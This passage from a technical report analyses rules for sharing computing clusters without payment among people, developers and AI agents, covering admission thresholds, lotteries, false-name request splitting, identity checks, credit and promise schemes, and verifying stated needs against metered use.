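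The operator could instead define need as the smallest amount an applicant can use. Kang and colleagues let an applicant's benefit rise as its slot grows beyond its need, so the rule would be truthful under this definition. But the slots would be very small. If all five applicants could make some use of 0.05, each would honestly ask for and receive 0.05, leaving 75% of the capacity idle.

How much this matters depends on the work. Memory comes closest to setting a hard minimum. A language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. Storing each parameter in half a byte lowers this minimum to one processor, because the model then takes up only 35 gigabytes, but it usually loses some quality.

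Search time has no such minimum. An agent that looks for a software bug for six hours instead of ten is less likely to find it, but it may still succeed. A training run that stops 10% early usually produces a model that is only slightly worse.

Many jobs can also substitute one resource for another. A job that can run on 20 GPUs for three hours or on 10 GPUs for six does not need a single fixed number of GPUs unless it has a deadline.

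The assumption is therefore most realistic for a single job that must fit a particular model into memory, and least realistic for a developer applying for a large grant of GPU hours. A group that asks for 300,000 hours may be planning a dozen experiments, and could still run eight of them with 200,000.

### When an applicant is unsure of its need

An applicant may face a hard minimum without knowing what it is. In that case, its best estimate of the minimum is usually the wrong request to send.

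Suppose that a usable slot is worth *v* to the applicant and an unusable one costs it *c*. Let *F*(*z*) be the probability, as the applicant sees it, that its need is no more than *z*. A slot of size *z* is then worth having if

*v* × *F*(*z*) ≥ *c* × (1 − *F*(*z*)),

which is the same as *F*(*z*) ≥ *c*/(*v* + *c*). The applicant should ask for the smallest amount that satisfies this condition. It will then win every slot worth having and no others.

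For example, let *v* be 9 and *c* be 1, and suppose the applicant thinks its need is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.20 and 0.40. The condition requires a probability of at least 10%, so the best request is 0.22, although the average need is 0.30. If an unusable slot does the applicant no harm, no request is better than zero.

On an ordinary cluster, users ask for too much because they fear their jobs will fail. Under the admission rule, the same uncertainty leads them to ask for too little, because winners receive the threshold amount however little they asked for. An operator that treats requests as forecasts of use would therefore underestimate use instead of overestimating it.

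### Ten copies get in and eleven do not

Copies of one AI system running the same task have exactly the same need, which is rare between two people. The theorem about ties then determines the outcome, because it requires the adjusted rule to treat equal requests alike.

Let *d* be 0.1 and suppose ten copies each need 0.10. Each copy faces nine other requests of 0.10. Since there is room for a tenth slot of that size, its threshold stays at 0.10. All ten get in and together use the whole capacity.

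Now add an eleventh copy. Each copy faces ten other requests of 0.10, and eleven slots of that size will not fit, so the rule lowers the threshold towards 1/11:

0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 1/11 ≈ 0.0991.

Because every copy asks for slightly more than that, the rule refuses all eleven, so adding one request cuts the cluster's use from 100% to zero.

If one developer runs all eleven copies, it can file ten requests instead of eleven. If the copies belong to eleven different users, each user would like someone else to withdraw, but no user gains by withdrawing.

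A rival can also cause the collapse deliberately. Suppose ten copies compete with a rival that needs 0.50. If the rival is honest, the ten copies get in and it gets nothing. If it asks for 0.10 instead, nobody gets anything. A penalty for holding an unusable slot would not stop the rival, because it never receives a slot.

### A lottery for slots of a fixed size

A lottery for fixed-size slots, which the theorem about ties does not cover, avoids the collapse. Suppose the operator announces ten slots of 0.10 each and draws lots among all applicants that ask for 0.10 or less. Each of the eleven copies then has a 10/11 chance of a place, and the cluster stays full.

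Requests of zero do less damage here because the operator fixes the size of a slot before anyone applies. But the result depends on how well the operator guesses that size. If only applicants that could use a slot entered the draw, the results for the original five would be as follows.

| Slots announced | Needs that would fit | Applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Five of 0.20 | 0.10, 0.18 | 2 |
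| Four of 0.25 | 0.10, 0.18, 0.22 | 3 |
| Three of 0.33 | 0.10, 0.18, 0.22, 0.30 | 3, chosen by lot |
| Two of 0.50 | All five | 2, chosen by lot |

The adjusted rule also admits three applicants, but it uses the requests to set a suitable size. The lottery does equally well with a good guess of the size, and worse otherwise.

The lottery also lacks the admission rule's preference for small needs, which lets that rule admit more applicants. With three slots of 0.33, the applicant that needs 0.10 could lose its place to the one that needs 0.30. Applicants that could not use a slot may also enter if they lose nothing by doing so. If all five enter the draw for four slots of 0.25, on average only 2.4 slots go to applicants that can use them.

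These losses are small for identical copies. An operator running thousands of instances of one system probably knows how much memory each instance takes, and all the copies need the same amount. A fixed-size lottery suits that case better than the adjusted rule, as long as nobody can enter the draw more than once.

### Splitting one request into five

The applicant that needs 0.50 has no chance under the adjusted rule if it files one request. Suppose it instead files five requests of 0.10 under different names. The operator sees six requests of 0.10, one of them genuine, along with the requests for 0.18, 0.22 and 0.30.

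Each request for 0.10 faces a threshold of 0.10, because six slots of that size fit within the capacity but six slots of 0.18 would not. The rule admits all six. The remaining three applicants face the same threshold and request more than 0.10, so they get nothing. The applicant that split its request gets the 0.50 it needs and displaces the two that need 0.18 and 0.22. The rule now serves two applicants instead of three and leaves 40% of the capacity unused.

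The trick is less reliable under the simple rule, which would admit five of the six equal requests by lot. The applicant would then get all five slots only one time in six.

An applicant that would have won anyway can gain too. If the applicant that needs 0.10 can use more, it can file two requests for 0.10 each. It then gets two slots of 0.22, or 0.44 in total, instead of one slot of 0.295. The applicant that needs 0.22 loses its place.

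Splitting works only if the applicant can combine the slots. Five separate groups of 10 GPUs may be useless for a training run that needs fast connections between all 50, but they are as good as one large group for running many small independent tasks.

None of this contradicts the proof that the rule is strategy-proof, because the proof assumes that each applicant files one request. Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo (2011) use a stricter standard in *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money*. A rule is false-name-proof if a participant always does best by reporting truthfully under a single name, even when it could use several. They note that extra names are especially tempting where nobody pays. A bidder who adds false bids to an auction may have to pay for unwanted items, while an extra free request carries little risk.

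The main example is choosing a point on a line, such as the hour for a cluster's nightly maintenance. The median of the stated favourites is strategy-proof but not false-name-proof. If three users want 1, 2 and 3 o'clock, the user who wants 1 can file three reports of 1 and move the median from 2 to 1.

Todo and colleagues prove that a false-name-proof rule must have a fixed default hour if it treats participants alike and never picks an hour that everyone would agree to change. The rule must pick the default if it lies between the earliest and latest favourites, and otherwise the favourite closest to it. Such rules exist, but the hour they pick depends much less on what participants want than the median does.

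Lotteries are also open to this kind of abuse. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, discuss a voting rule that lets one randomly chosen voter decide, and observe that a voter would register many times to improve the odds. Applicants in a lottery for slots have the same incentive. If eight applicants enter a draw for four slots, each has a 50% chance. If one of them enters eight times, its chance of getting at least one slot rises to 97%, and the chance for each of the others falls to 27%.

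### Checking who is behind a request

The operator could respond by checking identities and allowing each applicant one request. Conitzer and Yokoo describe several ways to make false names harder to use, but some of them work poorly for AI systems. A CAPTCHA is a test that people pass easily and computers do not, so it does not help when computers are legitimate applicants. A fee for each request would make splitting expensive, but it would be an external payment, which the operator has ruled out.

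The operator may not need to verify every participant's identity. Conitzer (2007), in *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, proposes checking only whether selected groups of requests came from different participants. As Conitzer and Yokoo explain the method, the operator first finds every group of requests that a single owner would have benefited from filing, then asks for proof of identity from at least two requests in each group. An owner who filed several requests can prove its identity for only one of them without revealing that it filed the others. The operator removes any request for which the proof isn't provided and repeats the process with the rest.

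Suppose the operator checks all six requests for 0.10. The applicant that needs 0.50 can back up only one of its five, so the other four drop out. When the operator runs the rule again, the surviving request wins a slot of 0.22, which is too small to use, so the applicant gains nothing by splitting. But the remaining false request still keeps out the honest applicant that needs 0.22, so the operator would also need a cost for unusable slots.

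All of this requires an identity to check, which AI systems do not have by default. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, note that anyone who holds a model's weights can run many copies at once, and that only a link to particular hardware can ensure that an instance is unique. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that AI agents that vote or transact on blockchains lack the biometrics or social connections used to verify people, and that no current standard guarantees that two agents are independent of each other.

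For admission, the operator needs to know on whose authority a request is made, but does not need to tell one copy from another. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the identity of a model, a configured agent, a running process, and the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts. If each running process had its own credential, the operator would count a thousand copies as a thousand applicants.

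Existing tools do this reasonably well when a person authorises an agent directly. Otsuka and colleagues find no deployed standard that can verify a longer chain, in which one agent authorises another, which authorises a third. An owner could therefore use such a chain to stay hidden.

Whether the rule's assumptions hold also depends on the setting. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, shared environments where several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A laboratory that allocates its own cluster can record who started each agent, and a national computing service can require applicants to declare their affiliates. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to require either.

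Even perfect identity checks leave a problem when one owner has several unrelated jobs. Suppose an owner has five that need 0.10 each. If the operator allows one request per owner, the honest request is for 0.50, but a slot of 0.10 would still let the owner finish one job. This violates the assumption that a smaller slot is worthless, and the owner gains by understating its need. If the operator allows one request per job, it has to distinguish five real jobs from one job cut into five pieces, which an identity check cannot do.

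### Whose interest a request serves

A rule can give someone a reason to be honest only if they want something. It is fairly clear what a company wants when it applies for computing time. But an AI system that fills in the request could be serving any of at least three interests, and the rule's guarantee means something different for each.

One possible source of an AI system's preferences is the goal in its instructions. If a user tells an agent to finish an analysis by Friday, a slot has value if it lets the agent finish by then and no value otherwise. This is close to the benefit that Kang and colleagues assume. But the goal changes with the task, and Bergemann and colleagues stress that in most settings an AI system's preferences depend on its instructions. Two runs of the same model can therefore have different needs, and an agent told to get as much computing power as possible would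 have no hard minimum.

Another candidate is a disposition that the system acquired in training. Bergemann and colleagues discuss two ways to understand such preferences. The first takes them literally, as the rewards that training built in, which may be complex and hard to discover. The second treats them only as a way to describe consistent behaviour. If a system's choices are coherent enough, an observer can treat it as if it were maximising some benefit, whatever goes on inside it.

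The second reading is enough for the admission rule, but the guarantee then depends on how the agent behaves. Suppose an agent always asks for 16 GPUs because most of the job scripts it learned from did so. It isn't trying to get a larger slot, so it will keep asking for 16 even under a rule that makes overstating pointless. The proof that it cannot gain by lying is still correct, but it doesn't predict what the agent will do. Likewise, a system trained to be honest might tell the truth even under a rule that rewards lying.

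The remaining candidate is the interest of the developer or user who deploys the system. That party can rewrite the instructions, retrain the model or start more copies, so it can respond to the rule even if no single agent does. It also cares about the combined result of all its requests, and strategy-proofness for each agent does not prevent it from gaining by splitting a job among several agents. In the split-request example, each of the five agents could be running a separate piece of the work and correctly reporting its own need of 0.10. Only their owner gains from dividing the job, because it needs 0.50 and would have got nothing with a single request.

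## Theory: dividing capacity by reported need, and using later rounds as the incentive

The admission rule suits jobs with a hard minimum. For work that can be partly done with less capacity, such as a search for software bugs, an operator can instead give every applicant some capacity and limit the largest shares. An applicant's need still means the capacity required for its whole task, even though a smaller amount is enough for part of it.

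### A common cap

Suppose four applicants need 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 of a cluster. Together they need 1.4, so the operator has to cut someone back. The uniform rule sets one cap for everyone. An applicant that asks for less than the cap gets what it asked for, and all the others get the cap. The operator chooses the cap that uses the whole capacity, which here is 0.35:

0.1 + 0.2 + 0.35 + 0.35 = 1.

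If the requests add up to less than the capacity, everyone gets what they asked for.

Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, studied this rule for people who must divide a fixed amount of work. Each person has a favourite share and likes other shares less the further they are above or below it. The group must assign all the work, so the rule also sets a common floor when people want too little in total. A cluster operator can skip the floor and leave the remaining capacity idle.

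The rule in effect offers each applicant any amount from zero up to a personal limit, which depends only on the other requests.

| Need | Amount received | Most it could get by asking for more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The applicant that needs 0.5 cannot get more than 0.35 by changing its request. If it asks for only 0.3, it gets 0.3 and is worse off, and the 0.05 it gave up goes to the applicant that needs 0.6. A request of zero would get it nothing, whereas under the admission rule such a request did as well as a truthful one.

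The applicants that need 0.1 and 0.2, however, could get more than they need by overstating their need. If the applicant that needs 0.2 asks for 0.4, the cap falls to 0.30 and it receives 0.30. It gains if it has any use for the extra 0.1, so the uniform rule is truthful only if surplus is worthless to applicants.

Even then, an applicant that is no worse off with a surplus has no reason to prefer the truth to this lie, which takes 0.05 from each of the two largest applicants. Sprumont makes the stronger assumption that a surplus leaves the applicant worse off, so in his model the lie does too. An operator could make a surplus undesirable by checking for unused capacity and penalising it.

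Kang and colleagues' admission rule works even if applicants value capacity beyond their need, but it requires that a slot smaller than the need be worthless to them. The uniform rule allows smaller slots to have value, provided applicants don't want more than they need. With these four applicants, the simple version of the admission rule would give 0.5 each to the two with the smallest needs and nothing to the others. The uniform rule gives the two smallest exactly what they need and splits the remaining 0.7 between the other two, who waste it if their jobs have a hard minimum.

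Sprumont also proved that the uniform rule is the only rule that is strategy-proof, treats applicants alike, and never gives anyone more than they want in a shortage. He first showed that, under a strategy-proof rule with this last property, a small change in one person's preferences cannot make that person's share jump. Each person must therefore receive their favourite share, or the closest amount to it within a lower and an upper limit set by the other reports. Equal treatment means that the same formula sets everyone's limits, and the fixed total then leaves only one possible formula. Serving applicants in a fixed order until the capacity runs out is also strategy-proof, but it favours whoever comes first.

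### Several resources at once

Most jobs need several resources, such as processors and memory. In 2011 Ghodsi and colleagues proposed dominant resource fairness for this case. It assumes each user runs many identical tasks, which need the resources in fixed proportions. A user's dominant share is the largest fraction of any one resource that the user holds. The rule raises all users' dominant shares together until a resource they need runs out.

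Suppose a cluster has 100 GPUs and 10,000 gigabytes of memory. Each of Ash's tasks takes 1 GPU and 400 gigabytes, and each of Birch's takes 8 GPUs and 100 gigabytes. Memory is Ash's dominant resource, because each task takes 4% of the memory but only 1% of the GPUs. Birch's dominant resource is GPUs. The rule lets Ash run 20 tasks and Birch 10, which gives Ash 80% of the memory and Birch 80% of the GPUs. All the GPUs are then in use.

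Ash cannot gain by misdescribing its tasks:

| Ash's claim for each task | What Ash receives | Tasks it can run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU and 400 GB (true) | 20 GPUs and 8,000 GB | 20 |
| 1 GPU and 800 GB | 11 GPUs and 8,900 GB | 11 |
| 4 GPUs and 400 GB | 50 GPUs and 5,000 GB | 12 |

Each false claim leaves Ash with too much of one resource and too little of the other. As with the uniform rule, truthfulness depends on the surplus being worthless. Here, that means extra memory must be useless without a GPU. Truthfulness also depends on each team needing the two resources in fixed proportions, because a team that can compress its model to save memory, with some loss of quality, has no single true proportion to report.

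### Giving up an ordinary place for a chance at a scarce one

The uniform rule treats a need of 0.5 the same whether the job is urgent or routine. To learn which job matters more, the operator needs something that applicants can give up. Cavallo (2014), in *Incentive Compatible Two-Tiered Resource Allocation Without Money*, uses a second tier for this purpose. Only one applicant can have a place on a fast cluster, but anyone can have a place on an ordinary one. All applicants value the ordinary place at 1, and each privately knows how much it values the fast place on the same scale.

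In Cavallo's example, four applicants value the fast place at 2, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2. The applicant with the highest report gives up its ordinary place for a lottery ticket for the fast place, and the other three get ordinary places. The ticket's chance of winning is 1 divided by the second-highest report, or 1/1.8, about 56%. If the ticket loses, the applicant gets nothing.

The ticket is worth 2 × 0.56 = 1.11 to the applicant with the highest value, so that applicant prefers it to an ordinary place. The applicant that values the fast place at 1.8 could win the ticket by reporting more than 2, but the ticket would then have a 1/2 chance of yielding the fast place and be worth only 0.9. The risk of ending up with nothing discourages exaggerated reports, as having to pay the second-highest bid does in an auction.

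The risk also reduces the total benefit. In the example, the expected total is 4.11, with 3 from the ordinary places and 1.11 from the ticket. If the operator ignored all reports and gave the fast place to an applicant chosen at random, the total would average 4.63. The truthful lottery does worse because it leaves the fast place empty 44% of the time. A better version by Cavallo returns some of this unused chance to the applicants without affecting their incentives. It raises the total to 4.33, which is still below the random draw.

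He proves that this problem is common. If the applicants' values are independent draws from one distribution with a rising hazard rate, no strategy-proof rule can beat a random draw on average. A rising hazard rate roughly means that the distribution has no long tail of extreme values, as with the uniform and normal distributions. The lottery can beat a random draw when a few applicants value the fast place far more than the rest do. In one such case with two applicants, the expected benefit to the applicant that receives the ticket is 3.17, compared with 3 for an applicant that receives the fast place at random.

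The prospects are better if somebody else can use the ordinary places that applicants give up, because the operator can then issue several tickets. Suppose no applicant values the fast place at more than 4. The operator gives the four highest bidders a 25% chance each, so the fast place is always filled. If the fifth-highest report is 3, each ticket also carries a 25% chance of an ordinary place and a 50% chance of nothing. This ticket is better than a certain ordinary place only for applicants that value the fast place at more than 3. Cavallo shows that as the number of applicants grows, the expected result approaches what an operator who knew every value could achieve.

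Both versions assume that an ordinary place is about equally useful to every applicant. An applicant whose model doesn't fit on the ordinary cluster gives up nothing by taking a ticket, so it will report whatever is most likely to win one.

### Requests that arrive one at a time

Under the rules so far, the operator collects every request before allocating anything. Often, though, it has to answer one applicant before hearing from the next. Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani (2026) study this problem in *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands*, with relief supplies in mind. The operator knows how needs are distributed but not what any particular applicant needs. An applicant's fill rate is the fraction of its need that it receives, and the operator wants to make the lowest fill rate as high as possible.

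Suppose Ash applies before Birch, and the operator knows that Birch needs 0.6 of the capacity. If Ash needs 0.5, the fairest division gives each of them 91% of what they need, so Ash gets 0.455. But if the operator calculates the division from Ash's report, Ash can claim to need 0.6 and receive 0.5.

The operator could instead announce in advance that Ash will get whatever it asks for, up to a cap of 0.6. If Ash needs 0.5, it then asks for 0.5, which leaves Birch with 83% of its need. This is less fair than the ideal 91%, and no better for Birch than Ash's lie. The cap helps when Ash needs more. If Ash needs 0.9, it could claim 1 under the other rule and take 0.625, leaving Birch with 63% of its need, while the cap leaves Birch with 67%. A lower cap would be fairer when Ash needs 0.5 but too strict when Ash needs 0.9, so the best cap depends on which needs are likely.

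Salamat and colleagues assume that an applicant's benefit rises by 1 for each unit up to its need, then falls by α for each unit beyond it. They show that under every truthful deterministic rule, the operator fixes a set of possible amounts before the applicant reports, then gives the applicant whichever amount in the set best suits its reported need. Under a cap, the set contains every amount from zero up to the cap.

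The set can also have gaps. Suppose Ash can have 0.2 or 0.4 but nothing in between. Ash is indifferent between the two when its need is

(0.2 + α × 0.4) / (1 + α).

With α = 3, the cutoff is 0.35. If Ash needs 0.3, it takes only 0.2 and leaves more for Birch, but if it needs 0.36, it takes 0.4 and wastes 0.04. If Ash loses less from surplus, the cutoff falls and Ash wastes more capacity.

For this reason, a simple cap is best when holding surplus does little harm. Salamat and colleagues prove this for two applicants if α is below a limit set by the distribution of the earlier applicant's need. The limit is 1 if larger needs are at least as likely as smaller ones throughout the range the operator could serve. It is always best to give the last applicant in any sequence what it asks for, up to whatever is left.

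When a surplus harms its holder, a rule with a gap can do better than a cap. In a case with α = 10, the best cap scored about 0.35 on the fairness measure, which runs from 0 to 1, and a rule with one gap scored about 0.37. Surplus GPU hours usually do their holder little harm, which favours the cap. But if the holder can use the surplus, neither kind of rule is truthful.

Salamat and colleagues also simulated three applicants who lie to an operator using the rule that would be best if they were honest. The fairness score fell by 36 percentage points on average when capacity was 40% of total expected need. It fell less when capacity was very scarce, because even a high report brings little, and when capacity was plentiful, because applicants get all they need without lying. The best truthful rule recovered only part of the loss.

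### Future slots in place of a price

Laboratories that share a cluster use it repeatedly, and some weeks matter more to them than others. *Multiagent Mechanism Design Without Money* (Balseiro, Gurkan and Sun, 2019) shows how an operator can use access in later weeks as an incentive to find out who values this week's slot most.

For each laboratory, the operator keeps a running promise, which is the total benefit that the laboratory can expect from future slots. A benefit one round later counts for only *β* times as much as the same benefit now, where *β* is a number between 0 and 1. A patient laboratory has a *β* close to 1. In each round, the mechanism works as follows:

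1. Each laboratory reports how much it values the current slot.
2. The operator multiplies each report by a weight, which is larger for laboratories with larger promises, and gives the slot to the one with the highest result.
3. The operator updates the promises. A higher report lowers a laboratory's own promise and raises the promises of the others.

Let *P*(*r*) be a laboratory's chance of getting the slot if it reports *r*, and let *W*(*r*) be the promise it can expect afterwards. If the slot is really worth *v* to it, its overall benefit is

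(1 − *β*) × *v* × *P*(*r*) + *β* × *W*(*r*).

The operator sets the promises so that this is greatest when *r* = *v*. A high report then benefits only laboratories that value the current slot highly enough. Future slots therefore work like the points that a designer can deduct from an AI system's reward, except that the laboratories already care about future slots.

This guarantee is weaker than strategy-proofness because honesty is best on average, provided the other laboratories are honest too. The operator must also know how each laboratory's values are distributed and be able to make long-term commitments.

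The mechanism is more efficient when the laboratories are more patient, because the operator's promises to them last longer. The operator can promise only slots that it will have, so a laboratory with a run of urgent weeks uses up its promise, and the operator must then favour the others even when this laboratory has the most urgent job. Once a promise is nearly exhausted, that laboratory's reports no longer affect the allocation, and it gets a small fixed chance of a slot each round. For more patient laboratories, a single slot is a smaller part of everything they expect to receive, so each report changes the promises by less. In Balseiro and colleagues' simulations, raising *β* increased the average time before a promise ran low from 409 rounds to 1,396.

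With two laboratories, the efficiency lost compared with an operator who knew all the values shrinks in proportion to 1 − *β*, and no mechanism can make it shrink faster. Moving from *β* = 0.9 to *β* = 0.99 cuts the guaranteed limit on the loss by a factor of ten. With *n* laboratories, the limit shrinks only in proportion to (1 − *β*) raised to the power 1/(*n* + 4), so the same change in *β* cuts it by about 15% when there are ten laboratories. Balseiro and colleagues think a better analysis might improve the limit for *n* laboratories.

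They also examine a simpler scheme, adapted from earlier work by Jackson and Sonnenschein, that limits how often a laboratory may report each level of urgency. Even an honest laboratory sometimes uses up its allowed reports of its true level and has to report a false one. With two laboratories, the resulting loss shrinks no faster than the square root of 1 − *β*.

If *β* is zero, promises are worthless, so the operator faces the single-round problem, in which an applicant's chance of a slot cannot depend on its report.

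### Credits for lending capacity

Credit schemes keep a simpler balance, measured in units of the resource. In *Credit Fairness*, Zahedi and Freeman (2026) consider participants that each contribute capacity to a shared pool. In each round, a participant can use every unit it receives up to its need, but none beyond that.

An operator could apply the uniform rule separately in each round, which would be strategy-proof but would keep no record of who had lent capacity to whom. Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar each contribute 1 unit per round. Ash and Birch need 2 units each in all three rounds, while Cedar needs nothing in the first two and 6 in the third. Ash and Birch each get 1.5 units per round in the first two rounds, and all three get 1 unit each in the third. In total, Ash and Birch receive 4 units each and Cedar receives 1, although each needed 6.

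Zahedi and Freeman's scheme, LendRecoup, gives a participant one credit for each unit it lends and takes one away for each unit it borrows. When capacity is short, each participant has first claim to as many units as it contributed, plus its credits or minus its debts. After two rounds, Cedar has 2 credits, and Ash and Birch each owe 1. Cedar can claim all 3 units in the third round, so each participant receives 3 units in total over the three rounds.

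This creates an incentive to understate need in order to save credits. Zahedi and Freeman give an example with three participants over five rounds, in which one of them gains by hiding a real need:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Received if honest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Received if it reports zero in round 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |

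The participant gives up 1 unit in the first round, then gets back 0.5 in the second and 1 in the fifth.

They use this example to prove that a rule cannot be strategy-proof if it treats participants alike, never wastes capacity that someone needs, and protects lenders in the way they define. LendRecoup does have a weaker property that they call online strategy-proofness. A participant can never gain within the current round by misstating its need, so it has to plan for later rounds to benefit from a lie.

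These results again depend on participants getting no value from amounts beyond their stated need. Zahedi and Freeman cite earlier work showing that if participants value this surplus even slightly, no rule that allocates round by round can be both efficient and strategy-proof.

### Debts for the harm a report does

Another approach is to guarantee honest participants a good result however the others behave. *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation* (Lin, Onyeze and colleagues, 2026) does this for *n* laboratories that share a server that can run one job per round. Each laboratory gets a new job every round. An unserved job waits in its laboratory's queue, but each round it has some chance of expiring, for example because a conference deadline has passed.

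Each laboratory reports how many important jobs it has waiting. With *n* laboratories, a job counts as important if it is in the top 1/*n* of the jobs that its laboratory typically gets, so with ten laboratories it must be in the top tenth. The operator then picks at random among the laboratories that report at least one important job. The operator never has to compare one laboratory's idea of importance with another's.

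A dishonest laboratory could claim to have an important job in every round. The operator therefore keeps an account for each pair of laboratories, recording how much one laboratory's reports have reduced the service the other can expect.

Suppose only Ash and Birch share the server, Ash reports before Birch, and unserved jobs expire at once. Half of each laboratory's jobs are important. Before Ash reports, Birch has a 3/8 chance of having an important job and getting it served. If Ash claims an important job, Birch's chance falls to 1/4, and the operator adds 1/8 to Ash's debt. If Ash reports no important job, Birch's chance rises to 1/2, and the operator subtracts 1/8 from Ash's debt.

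Ash has an important job half the time, so when it reports honestly, its debt drifts up and down around zero. If it claims an important job every round, its debt reaches 10 after 80 rounds. Once the debt passes a set limit, the operator counts Ash's reports as zero until the debt falls back. In the long run, Ash can make only as many claims as it would have made honestly.

When jobs can wait, one report affects the queue for many rounds, so the operator estimates the harm from that report by simulating the queue twice, once with the actual report and once with a typical honest one.

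Lin and colleagues measure success against an ideal in which each laboratory gets its most valuable jobs served, up to an equal share of the rounds. Over a long enough period, an honest laboratory can secure at least 63% of this ideal, even if all the others collude against it. This fraction approaches 100% when jobs can wait a long time. If the server instead went to a random laboratory each round, a laboratory whose valuable jobs are rare might get only 5% of them served, assuming 200 laboratories and a 10% chance of expiry per round.

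Under this guarantee, the shortfall from the ideal over *T* rounds grows in proportion to the square root of *n* × *T*, ignoring logarithmic factors. If we also ignore constants, the shortfall with ten laboratories is about a third of the ideal after 10,000 rounds and 3% after a million. A cluster that allocates a slot every few minutes might run that many rounds, but a programme that invites applications twice a year will not.

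This scheme is not strategy-proof either. Suppose Ash values only half of its jobs that count as important. If everyone else is honest, Ash does better by reporting only the jobs it values. Reporting fewer jobs lets the server clear the other laboratories' queues sooner, which leaves more room for Ash's valuable jobs later.

### What repetition requires

The promise, credit and debt schemes all assume a fixed set of participants. Each laboratory must want slots in later rounds, and its record must stay attached to it even if it opens a new account.

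A simple calculation shows how these conditions interact. Let *g* be what a participant gains now by lying, and *L* what it would lose in later rounds because of the lie. Let *k* be the cost of starting again under a new account, and *r* the chance that the participant comes back at all. A participant that comes back will choose the cheaper of the two costs, so lying does not pay if

*g* ≤ *r* × (the smaller of *L* and *k*).

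Suppose a participant would gain 3 by lying now but lose 5 later if it returns, and it has a 90% chance of returning. If it can't open a new account, its expected loss is 4.5, so honesty is better. If it can return under a new account and lose only 2, perhaps because newcomers wait a few rounds for full priority, its expected loss falls to 1.8 and lying is better. The operator can increase that loss by making newcomers wait longer, but honest newcomers then have to wait too.

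The risk depends on what a new account receives. In Zahedi and Freeman's model, every participant brings its own capacity to the pool, so a debtor that opened a new account to escape its debts would have to contribute again. Public computing programmes give capacity to applicants that contribute none, so debts would have little effect if each new account started with a full claim. Under Lin and colleagues' scheme, a new account would also start with no debts, so an owner could exaggerate until it reached the limit and then move to another account.

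### Developers, agents and single runs

Whether an AI system or its developer meets these conditions depends on who holds the balance.

| Holder | Lasting identity | Stake in later rounds | Ease of starting again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Usually, as a registered company or university | Yes, if it expects to apply again | Moderate, through affiliates |
| Deployed agent | Only if a credential ties it to its owner | Only if its instructions or training give it one | Easy, by launching a copy |
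| Single model run | None after the run ends | None by default | Every run is a new start |

Developers come closest, because a company that trains models every few months has good reason to protect its standing with a national computing service. A startup that needs one large grant to survive has much less reason to do so, and may rationally use up all its future priority at once.

With a deployed agent, the operator can attach the balance to the owner, who will still be there after the agent has finished. This gives the owner a reason to be honest, but the agent writes the request. If its instructions say only to finish an analysis by Friday, it has no reason to save credits for the following week and will spend them as if they had no later use. The owner therefore has to tell the agent what the credits are worth or limit how many it can spend.

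A single model run has no later rounds, so its *β* is zero in Balseiro and colleagues' terms, and under their mechanism it would always report the highest possible value. A developer could change this by training the model on the total benefit over many linked rounds. The model may then learn to save credits even though each run ends after one request. If the developer instead scores every round separately, the model will learn to ignore later rounds.

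LendRecoup encourages honest reports from participants that ignore the future. The scheme is online strategy-proof, so a run that optimizes only for the current round cannot gain by misstating its need. Only a participant that expects to be there in round five, such as a developer with a long-term plan, has a reason to tell the lie in the five-round example.

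## Theory: checking stated needs against actual use

A computing cluster records how many GPUs, how much memory and how many hours each job uses. The operator can compare this record with what the applicant asked for, and so discourage false reports without charging anyone and, in some designs, without relying on later rounds.

### Ruling out some lies

The proof that identical slots reveal nothing used two conditions. The first, *p*(*a*) ≥ *p*(*b*), keeps an applicant whose true report is *a* from gaining by reporting *b*, and the second, *p*(*b*) ≥ *p*(*a*), does the same for the opposite lie. If a meter already makes it impossible to report *b* when the truth is *a*, the operator can drop the first condition and give a report of *b* a better chance of a slot than a report of *a*.

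Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied this situation with a model in which a participant's true type determines which reports it can make. They asked when the revelation principle still holds. Under this principle, if some rule can achieve an outcome, so can a rule under which everyone reports truthfully. Economists rely on it to justify considering only truthful rules, but it can fail when some lies are impossible.

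For example, suppose applicants need 10, 20 or 30 GPUs, and the meter can detect any overstatement of more than 10. The operator wants to admit those that need 20 or 30 and send the rest to a smaller machine. If it admits every report of 20 or more, applicants that need 10 will report 20 and get in. If it admits only reports of 30, applicants that need 20 will report 30 and get in, but those that need 10 would be caught if they did the same. The second rule gives the operator the outcome it wanted, but only because some applicants lie. No truthful rule could achieve that outcome, because it would have to admit reports of 20, and applicants that need 10 would then report 20.

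The principle holds if, whenever *a* can pass for *b* and *b* can pass for *c*, *a* can also pass for *c*. A meter that stops all overstatement meets this condition, but one that allows small overstatements does not.

Preventing overstatement can sometimes replace payments entirely. Ceppi and colleagues describe a result by Fotakis, Krysta and Ventre about a government that allocates business licences to companies, each of which wants one particular set of cities. If the government can prevent overbidding by checking that winners have enough stock to sell, every allocation rule that would work with payments also works without them. The result does not hold if a company would accept either of two sets.

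### Holding applicants to what they declare

An operator can also let applicants exaggerate and then hold them to what they claimed. Koutsoupias's *Scheduling without payments* analyses this for machines whose owners want to avoid work. Each owner declares how long its machine would take to do a task, and a machine that gets the task must spend at least that long on it, even if it could finish sooner.

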